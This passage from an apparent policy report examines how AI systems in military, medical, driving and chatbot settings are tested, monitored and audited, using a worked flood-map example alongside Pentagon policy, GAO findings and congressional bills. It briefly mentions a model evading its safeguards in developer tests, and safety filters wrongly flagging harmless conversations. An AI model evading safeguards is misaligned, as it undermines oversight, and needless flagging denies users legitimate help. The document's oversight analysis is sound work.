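Finally, the testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. The army buys the truck, trains its users and usually runs the trial. An officer whose career depends on the project may be reluctant to report that it failed. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to make testing more independent. The director sits outside the armed services, oversees their operational tests, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. A carmaker's testers face similar pressure, but outside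 regulators and civil courts can investigate a car crash more easily than a military one.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy responds to a different concern, that testing and other procedures take too long. It directs the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not imposed by law. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's reasoning that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

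There is a serious argument here, because the alternative to a new model is often an older and worse one. Suppose the engineers' present map strands ten trucks a month. A new model will probably strand five, but there is one chance in ten that it has a hidden fault and will strand 40. If they adopt it at once and never notice the fault, they lose on average

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 trucks a month

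This is already better than ten. Now suppose that a one-month test would reliably reveal the fault. The engineers lose ten trucks during the test and afterwards

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 trucks a month

because they keep the old map if the new one fails. Over the first month, adopting at once is better. After six weeks the two choices have cost the same, and from then on testing first is better. If the vendor replaces the model every month, a one-month test never pays for itself, and the engineers need a faster test.

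If the engineers noticed the fault in use within a week and went back to the old map, however, adopting at once would be better no matter how long the model stayed in service. Fast adoption is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, as when a chatbot drafts a memo that its user reads. It is hardest to defend for target lists, because the military may never learn that a truck it destroyed was not a launcher.

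In the June memorandum, the White House tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Its definition of robustness also includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can never cover those outside conditions completely because there is no list of them to sample from.

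One provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which a mission depends without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wrote this after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, mainly to keep suppliers from restricting or disabling a tool. It should also help testers directly, because the system they tested stays materially the same until the government approves a change, and they then have a clear point at which to rerun their tests.

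The memorandum also required the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation within 120 days, by October 3. It is not publicly known whether they did. They may have met the deadline without publishing anything, because the methods go first to two White House officials for review and parts may be classified. The White House also asked for a roadmap that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

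### Criticism and the shortage of testers

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers were "long overdue for removal", but object that the Pentagon removed them without building the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On May 1 it increased the number of companies whose frontier AI could run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. If each company released four models a year, testers would have to assess one about every 11 days.

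They also argue that rushed testing can slow adoption. If nobody has identified how a model fails, its users will discover the failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, since a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates looks reliable even when it is wrong.

Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark as evidence that reliability varies by task. Frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of its short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, and models had to answer those questions from memory, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform when working from military documents. Reliability does vary by task, but the Pentagon would need its own tests to measure it for military uses.

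Part of their criticism of the memorandum goes too far. They write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's published text. They also complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. It does specify who must write the test methods and a joint strategy for managing risk. Their complaint is right on the most important point, though, because the memorandum does not specify who will run the tests on each new model and provides no money for them.

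The speed-up has also fallen behind schedule. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office responsible for independent operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by a further two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

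The armed services have their own testers, so operational testing continues despite these cuts. The cuts mainly weaken the people who can contradict a service about its own weapon. In March 2026, the Pentagon asked industry for a tool to evaluate AI models. Such a tool could run a protected test set overnight, but people would still have to write the specification, arrange the exercise and tell a general that the system failed.

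### What Congress may require

Congress had already ordered a slower assessment process. Under the 2026 defence act, a team from across the department must produce a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on all major AI systems by January 2028. At the pace of the January strategy, the Pentagon could adopt and replace several generations of models before then. The act sets no performance thresholds. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users. For example, a targeting tool used by 60 staff would not count as major, though it could do more damage than a chatbot used by thousands.

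The drafts of the 2027 act contain more about testing. In May a House subcommittee proposed three relevant sections, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One would set an objective of deploying new models on the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The department would still have to follow existing test rules and keep a register of each model's versions and performance. It would also report to Congress each year, but the metrics that the section specifically requires measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a model, not whether the model works.

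Another section of the act would close much of the gap around Maven. The department would have to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies within a year of enactment to cover AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force, including planning and target development. The new policies would have to match testing and training to the mission's risk and include periodic reviews of approved systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to planning a "big change".

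The third would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, which matter because they are more common than accidents, which are rare. Soldiers and contractors could report in good faith without being punished. If an incident needed a department-wide response, officials would have to confirm that any fix was in place before operational use continued.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version, which would write the existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing the weapons. It would require that operators have a way to intervene and that the systems record how they selected targets. Investigators could use these records to find out whether a wrong strike began with a bad photograph, a bad model or a hurried officer. The Senate draft would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring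 that these systems work against adversaries who adapt, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed cut to the office's budget.

None of this was law by December 8, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it described as negotiated text. Negotiators may have changed or dropped provisions from the committee drafts. The House also published a version, and differences between the two remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, the availability of its annual reports, regional test hubs, and an alternative route for testing some programmes.

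A separate Senate bill focuses on companies that supply models already in use. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it in October, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. It would cover contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding them material. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

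These reports would show the department problems that only the developer can see, such as a model that evaded its safeguards in the company's own tests, but not how often the model misreads a map at a headquarters. The developer may never find out about such a mistake on an isolated network, so the bill would work best alongside the House's programme for reports from soldiers.

### International guidance

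International texts are much less detailed about methods, but some apply to more systems. More than 50 states, though not China, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for military AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be rigorously tested within those uses throughout its life. Its definition of military AI includes decision aids, so a state that follows it should test software that draws up target lists as well as missiles that use AI.

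The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government set up, argues in *Responsible by Design* (2025) that armed forces should build responsibility into a system from its design onwards. American, Chinese and other experts have drawn up model practices through their own dialogue. These documents do not bind any government, and endorsing them does not require an army to publish error rates.

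Rival armed forces are unlikely to show each other their test results. They could more easily compare procedures, such as who plays the enemy, whether testers can block fielding, and which changes to a system require a new test.

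## Monitoring systems in use

The engineers' operational test covered 80 night convoys. Once they field the flood map, it may guide that many convoys in a week, on roads and in weather that the test did not include. Testers will no longer choose the photographs or take measurements at the roadside. The map's owner therefore has to decide in advance what to record and who will act on the records.

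### A monitoring system for the flood map

The relief agency has the easier job. Each time the model labels a stretch of road, the software logs the photograph's time, place and camera, the model version, the probability that the road is blocked, and the label the planner saw. Later entries record what the planner decided, which convoy used the road and what its driver found. Entries about the same label need a common reference number. Without one, the agency would know that a truck hit water on Tuesday but not which photograph had misled the planner. Linking the entries is often difficult because the drones, the map and the dispatch desk may run on separate software.

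Before the model processes a photograph, a simpler program checks it against the stated conditions. The program can use a clock to check whether the photograph is more than six hours old, and an ordinary map to check whether the road is paved. Unfamiliar scenery is harder to recognise and requires a statistical measure of how much the photograph differs from those in the original test. Suppose 100 of the day's 5,000 photographs fall outside the conditions. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 139 photographs, 49 of them needlessly, and miss ten. The resulting map should show the flagged roads in grey, as unknown. Staff also count the grey stretches, because a map that is two-thirds grey is useless even though it is safe.

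People then have to check some of the answers. The agency already visits 20 randomly chosen stretches a day, including roads marked as blocked. If a fifth of the roads are under water and the model only just meets its specification, about 40 stretches in 1,000 are dry but marked blocked, and two are flooded but marked open. On its visits, the agency will find a dry stretch marked blocked on more than half of all days, but a missed flood only about once in 25 days. Drivers will find missed floods much faster, because ten convoys a day, each crossing 20 stretches marked open, will meet one about every two days. But planners tend to choose roads they know, so drivers seldom test the doubtful ones.

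The visits also have to be prompt. Water that covered a road in the morning may be gone by the afternoon, so someone who arrives the next day could record a correct label as a mistake.

Planners' overrides are hard to interpret as a measure of the model's accuracy, because the override rate also depends on how many mistakes planners notice. If the model is wrong about 4% of stretches and planners notice half of the mistakes, they overrule 2%. If the error rate doubles to 8% but planners trust the map so much that they notice only a quarter of the mistakes, they still overrule 2%. The software should therefore prompt planners for a reason with each override, and staff should visit some of the overruled stretches to check whether the model or the planner was right.

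Complaints have a similar weakness. One expert told Rao and colleagues that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The dispatcher could instead ask every returning driver whether they met water on a road marked open, and record "don't know" as an answer. Villagers who received no food need a telephone number to call, since they never see the map and no driver reaches them.

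An alarm is useful only if it reaches somebody with the authority to act. At the agency, a duty coordinator is on call by telephone day and night. Any planner may ignore the map for a particular route without asking. The coordinator may restrict the map to some districts or withdraw it at any hour, without consulting the vendor. Only the director may restore it, and only after someone has explained what went wrong. The agency makes the map easier to withdraw than to restore because it counts a stranded truck as 20 times worse than a detour.

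Vadlamani and colleagues point out that problems in a deployed system need correcting too quickly to retrain the whole model. A permanent fix usually comes later, so the coordinator needs a fallback that works immediately. Here the fallback is the old method of telephoning local drivers, which planners should practise one day a month.

Too many false alarms can make a monitoring system useless. If the agency tracks seven measurements in each of its 20 districts, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, there will be at least one false alarm on about three days out of four, and the coordinator will soon stop checking them. The agency can review most of the measurements weekly, including the drift tests described earlier, and reserve phone alerts for the few that would justify withdrawing the map.

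### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own question. The table applies them to the flood map and lists who should hear about a problem first.

| Category | Question | Measurements for the flood map | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Errors found on visits, floods met on roads marked open, share of grey stretches | Duty coordinator |
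| Operational | Is the service consistently available? | Minutes from photograph to map, hours offline, missing log entries | Technician |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | Overrides and who was right, drivers' answers, age of the map when planners use it | Head of training |
| Security | Can somebody attack or misuse it? | Altered photographs, logins from unknown accounts | Security officer |
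| Compliance | Does its use follow laws and rules? | Use for camp sites or ambulances, photographs kept too long | Legal adviser |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Days each village waits for food, complaints from villages, damage to roads that carry all the detours | Director |

The list is useful mainly for finding gaps in monitoring. A technician who sets up monitoring will probably start with the operational row, because computers produce those numbers automatically, but a map can be online all week and still be wrong. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the rows overlap. For example, an override may result from an error in the model (functionality) or from a planner's distrust of it (human factors).

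The experts consulted for the paper devoted a larger share of their comments to human factors than the published literature did, and a smaller share to security. The paper suggests that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems work together.

### Hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days, so an early warning is valuable. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which supplied their medical records software, although outsiders had published little about how well the model worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital.

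A study of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to the patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. A random patient with sepsis had a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors recognise many cases unaided, so the model's alerts matter most for patients with sepsis whom doctors have not treated promptly. It flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

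These results come from one hospital and an old version of the model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. But the case shows that a system can spread widely before its users know its error rate, even though the hospitals had all the data they needed to calculate it.

Using records from the same hospital, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's measured accuracy depended on which scores they counted. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model apparently drew on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Monitoring that counts late predictions can therefore make a model look accurate even when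 its warnings add nothing to what doctors already know. The flood agency would make the same mistake if it credited its model for marking a road as blocked after a driver had reported it.

A newer, larger study of medical AI in everyday use had better results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists examined each woman's X-rays, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI support. The software labelled some examinations as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass an image that it rated as highly suspicious.

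In the 260,739 cases where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other cases. The 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from about 6% to 31%. Radiologists did not call back more women for further tests in the cases where the viewer was used. The viewer's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

This comparison is much better than none, but the radiologists decided when to use the AI, so part of the difference could come from their using it for certain kinds of image. The team weighted the cases so that the two groups matched on who had read the images and on the AI's assessment, but could not correct for unrecorded reasons for using the AI. It will also take years to learn how many of the extra cancers would have harmed the women.

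Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, regularly publishes its own researchers' comparison of the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had been in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, with about three crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. These figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

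The calculation requires two counts of crashes and two of miles, but it is easy to get wrong. Waymo uses its own mileage and the crash reports that it must send to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police reports and official estimates of the miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because, when two human-driven cars collide, the human total includes the miles of both. Crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

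Waymo then gives dense districts more weight in the figure for human drivers, because crashes are more common there and its taxis do much of their driving in them. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit each city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

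The official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo still can't match the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include people who are drunk or exhausted, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo's figures therefore show what happens when its taxis replace average driving, not how they compare with a sober, attentive person in a new car. They also reveal little about deaths alone, because American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance.

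The crash figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo's excellent record on city streets was no evidence of how its cars would perform in those zones.

Waymo's method has passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has also checked the claim using its own method. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers reviewed the crash reports that driverless car companies filed from 2021 to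 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22% of these to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had been in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

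The check was not fully independent, because the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, calls its method of classifying reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. There is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less on familiar city streets, but outsiders have no routine way to notice if that changes.

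### What people ask language models to do

The developer of a general-purpose model does not know in advance what customers will use it for, and reading their conversations to find out would expose illnesses, debts and company secrets. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic describe an alternative in *Clio*. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few people and removes descriptions that could still identify somebody. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

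Tamkin and colleagues applied this to a million conversations with Claude. Building websites and apps was the largest use, at over 10%. People also asked Claude to interpret dreams, analyse football matches, referee fantasy games and help them prepare for disasters. Probably no one had tested the model's flood advice against a relief agency's standards, yet some people were presumably relying on it.

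The method also revealed misuse that cannot be seen in any single conversation, such as a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. It showed that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged harmless conversations, including some from job seekers who uploaded their CVs, and had missed some harmful content in translation requests. The team tested the method on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

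*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a later study, also used software to classify messages so that no researcher had to read them. It found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming. The two studies use different categories, but the contrast with Claude supports a warning by Tamkin and colleagues, quoted in the NIST report, that such patterns may not carry over to other AI systems. A developer therefore can't assume that people use its system the way they use a competitor's.

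Grouping conversations reveals their topics better than users' intentions or the results. Someone who asks how to survive a flood may live by a river or be writing a novel, and the conversation rarely shows whether the advice worked. The method also covers only accounts that the monitoring organization can access. Some employees who have an approved AI tool still ask certain questions on a different service on their own phones, which their employer can't monitor.

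The relief agency could group its planners' requests to the chat assistant each week, give each group a title, and compare the titles with the assistant's written purpose. A title such as "choosing sites for tents" would show that planners had given the assistant a job that no test covered. The owner of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, could do the same with its users' prompts, and would then need to read far fewer of them.

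### What monitoring can't show

Suppose the number of stranded trucks falls from ten a month to five after the agency adopts the map. The map may have caused the drop, or the river may have gone down. Monitoring alone can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many trucks would have been stranded without the map. Waymo's cars could be compared with human drivers in the same counties, and the German study could compare examinations with and without AI. The flood agency has no similar comparison unless it first introduces the map in some randomly chosen districts.

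Successful warnings can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alarms, 30 of them for patients who would otherwise develop sepsis. Doctors respond quickly and prevent half of those cases, so the records show 15 correct alarms and 85 false ones. The more cases doctors prevent, the worse the model looks, and retraining it on these records will teach it not to flag patients it should. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording what doctors did after each alarm, but it can't observe what would have happened if they had done nothing.

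Some harms also go unreported. The agency can estimate how many if it has two separate sources. Suppose drivers report meeting deep water 12 times in a month, the trucks' position records show trucks turning back at water 15 times, and six incidents appear in both. The drivers reported six of the 15 incidents in the position records, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is 12/0.4 = 30, and nine incidents appear in neither source. This estimate assumes that the sources are independent. If serious incidents are more likely to appear in both, the true total is higher than 30.

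Finally, people change how they work once a system is in use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before and some after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. A likely explanation is that they had become used to the software's help, but the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. A monitor attached to the AI would not have detected the decline, because it occurred in examinations done without the AI. The flood agency's monthly day without the map would give it a chance to notice any loss of skill among its planners.

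### Monitoring in war

The army engineers can use the same log, but much of it will arrive late or not at all. If 30 of 40 convoys report back and three of those met deep water, the share of all convoys that met it could be anywhere from 3 in 40 (7.5%), if none of the missing ten did, to 13 in 40 (32.5%), if all of them did. The missing convoys probably did worse than the 10% found among those that reported, because jamming is likely to be worst where the fighting is, and drivers there have less time to study the road. The trucks should store their logs and send them once they regain contact, and officers should see the number of missing reports beside every error rate.

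Somebody eventually learns whether the road on the flood map was dry, but the result of an attack is often much harder to confirm. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military's most senior officer called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only 19 days later, after journalists had visited the site and studied security camera footage. As far as is publicly known, AI did not choose the target. But a monitor for a targeting system would have recorded the strike as a success until then, and where reporters cannot reach the site, such an error might never be corrected.

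Isolated networks also prevent the vendor from accessing the system, as with Claude at the Pentagon. An expert consulted by NIST asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment with no outside connection, and Rao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. In practice, the armed forces have to monitor the system themselves, with their own staff and software inside the network. They can then send the vendor a description of each fault, or recreate it with unclassified pictures. This takes time, and the vendor may be unable to reproduce the fault.

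An enemy can also exploit the monitoring. If the engineers withdraw the map whenever the enemy seems to have falsified it, the enemy could deprive the whole army of it by putting a few tarpaulins on unimportant roads. The engineers should be able to withdraw the map for one area at a time, and they should keep the rule for withdrawing it secret. A truck that transmits its log may also reveal its position.

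### Privacy, secrecy and visibility

A log with enough detail to explain a failure usually has enough to identify people. Even without names, the times and details of someone's activity can reveal who they are. Planners may stop recording their overrides if they learn that a supervisor reads them, and the agency would then lose one of its best sources of information. The agency could replace names with codes, let only two or three people match the codes to names, and promise not to use the log for appraisals.

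Grouping protects people's identities but hides rare uses. If five planners use the chat assistant to choose camp sites and the software discards every group of fewer than 25 people, this excluded use will never appear in the weekly list. Lowering the limit to three would reveal it but would probably also identify the planners. The agency can keep the high limit for general exploration and, after telling staff, search separately for the few uses it has expressly forbidden.

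Information about the same system is also scattered among several parties. According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), companies that host a model know which businesses have built it into their products, those businesses know how people use the products, and the people affected know about the harm. Even customers who want to help a vendor meet its monitoring duty under Article 72 of the EU AI Act may be unable to, because the law can forbid them to share logs containing personal data without consent.

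Stein and Dunlop point out that governments already receive sensitive data in other fields. Britain's statistics office, for example, continuously receives anonymised data on card payments. But they warn that governments scanning people's conversations with AI would restrict political freedom, and they mention arguments for monitoring use only in high-risk industries and businesses that run autonomous agents. That limit seems sensible, because a company whose software agents move money or dispatch trucks has a weaker claim to privacy than somebody asking a chatbot about a divorce, and its mistakes are more likely to hurt other people.

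The engineers' log would show an enemy the army's supply routes, so it has to stay secret while the routes are in use. But not every figure derived from the log needs the same secrecy. The army could give legislators the share of convoys that met water, the number of missing reports and the number of times it withdrew the map, and publish these figures a year later. For a targeting system, the equivalent figures would be how many strikes were checked afterwards and how many of those had hit the wrong target. The first number matters as much as the second, because an army that checks few of its strikes will find few mistakes even if it has made many.

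## Audits of practice and investigations of failures

The relief agency may promise to visit 20 stretches of road a day, then stop in the second week because the staff are tired and someone else needs the car. An auditor can discover this by comparing the promise with the records. An investigator usually arrives after an accident, such as a truck going into the river, and works backwards to the cause.

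There seems to be no public count of how many organisations monitor the AI systems they use. The nearest substitutes are a survey of ten Pentagon projects, a review of documents about medical devices, and notes from NIST's workshops on monitoring.

### Ten Pentagon projects

The Defense Department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for it, which encourage verification and "real-time monitoring", among other things. In October 2026 GAO published a study of how the department applies these tenets. The study's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

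The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the army, navy, air force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey therefore predates the January 2026 strategy, which put speed first.

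Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Four said no requirement for their project matched the department's tenets. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may only mean that nobody had planned monitoring yet. But that is the best time to plan it. The flood map's log, for instance, is much easier to design before the drones, map and dispatch desk are all in service.

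The Responsible AI Division, which should help such projects, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that the division's job was to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. They thought the division was unlikely to fill the remaining posts while the department was restructuring it. As of April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

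A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, so the survey took place at the end of a long gap between meetings. According to Bot Mutiny, respondents also said that the Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools on classified networks and that the Air Force found suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed, but had done neither by October 22, according to NPR.

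GAO warns that ten cases cannot show how common any of this is across the department. The department had counted 378 use cases by February, and officials think the true number is higher. If 378 is the full total and all ten answers are correct, the number of cases with monitoring planned could be anything from 7 to 375, or 2% to 99%. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the seven with monitoring planned would give a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%, too wide to tell whether most projects plan to monitor their systems.

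### Checking what people say they do

The survey recorded what officials expected to happen, and they may have been wrong. People also tend to give answers that make them look good, so the admissions to auditors that nobody had thought about monitoring are probably more reliable than the seven positive answers.

The coordinator at the relief agency says that staff visit roads every day. An auditor there could check this by picking some days at random and looking for the visits in the log. If staff skip one day in five, a random sample of ten days has an 11% chance of including no skipped day. With fourteen days, the chance falls below 5%. This calculation uses the same formula that was used to set the length of the flood model's test.

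Staff can also fill in a log without leaving their desks, so the auditor could compare it with the position records of the agency's car. The auditor could also test the alarm directly by feeding ten false reports of flooded convoys into the system, with the director's agreement and on a day when no trucks are moving, and seeing whether the coordinator's telephone rings. This test takes an hour and provides better evidence about the alarm than any questionnaire.

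### Surveillance plans on paper

The 9% figure for medical AI that Dolin and colleagues cite comes from a review of all 692 AI devices on the FDA's list from 1995 to 2023, so it does not have the problem of a small sample. The reviewers read the public summary for each device and found that 62, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, meaning one that collects new data as doctors use the device. Dolin and colleagues describe this more loosely as a "surveillance plan".

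The review is limited because it measured what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company may monitor its device without mentioning it in the summary, or describe a study and never carry it out. The reviewers found a performance study in 487 summaries but a number of patients in only 257, so at least 230 describe a study without giving its size, which the maker certainly knew. A summary that omits a monitoring plan is therefore poor evidence that the maker has none. The 9% is a better measure of how much a hospital can learn about monitoring from the public summary before it buys the device.

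### Why monitoring doesn't happen

Participants in NIST's three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts, offered some explanations. They told Rao and colleagues that customers have little reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and that costs rise when a person has to check the outputs. Qualified staff are also hard to hire. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

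Others did not know what to measure. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and said it was often unclear what the plan was after someone found an anomaly. The flood agency has such a plan because it decided in advance to take the map out of use if three convoys out of ten were flooded.

Incident reporting is a further problem, because an organisation that reports its failures looks worse than one that keeps quiet. Participants said that incentives to report are lacking, and that it is unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. One observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never produce a single event worth reporting. For example, if the flood map delays every village's food by half a day, journalists will not write about any one delivery.

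Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what workshop participants said and from excerpts of 87 papers, which reviewers sorted by theme. This evidence shows that the obstacles exist, and the papers often mention the same ones, but it can't show how many organisations each obstacle stops. People who attend a workshop on monitoring presumably care about it more than most, so practice elsewhere may well be worse than these discussions suggest.

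### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. The version used in Iraq followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But it raised the same testing problem as modern AI, because its software classified objects faster than its crew could check its classifications.

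In March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the Tornado's flight path met the software's rules for recognising such missiles. The rules were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and they had about a minute to decide.

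Two days later, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy radar and fired at it, without hurting anyone. On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the first accident had led commanders to keep launchers on standby. When officers saw the supposed missile, they ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

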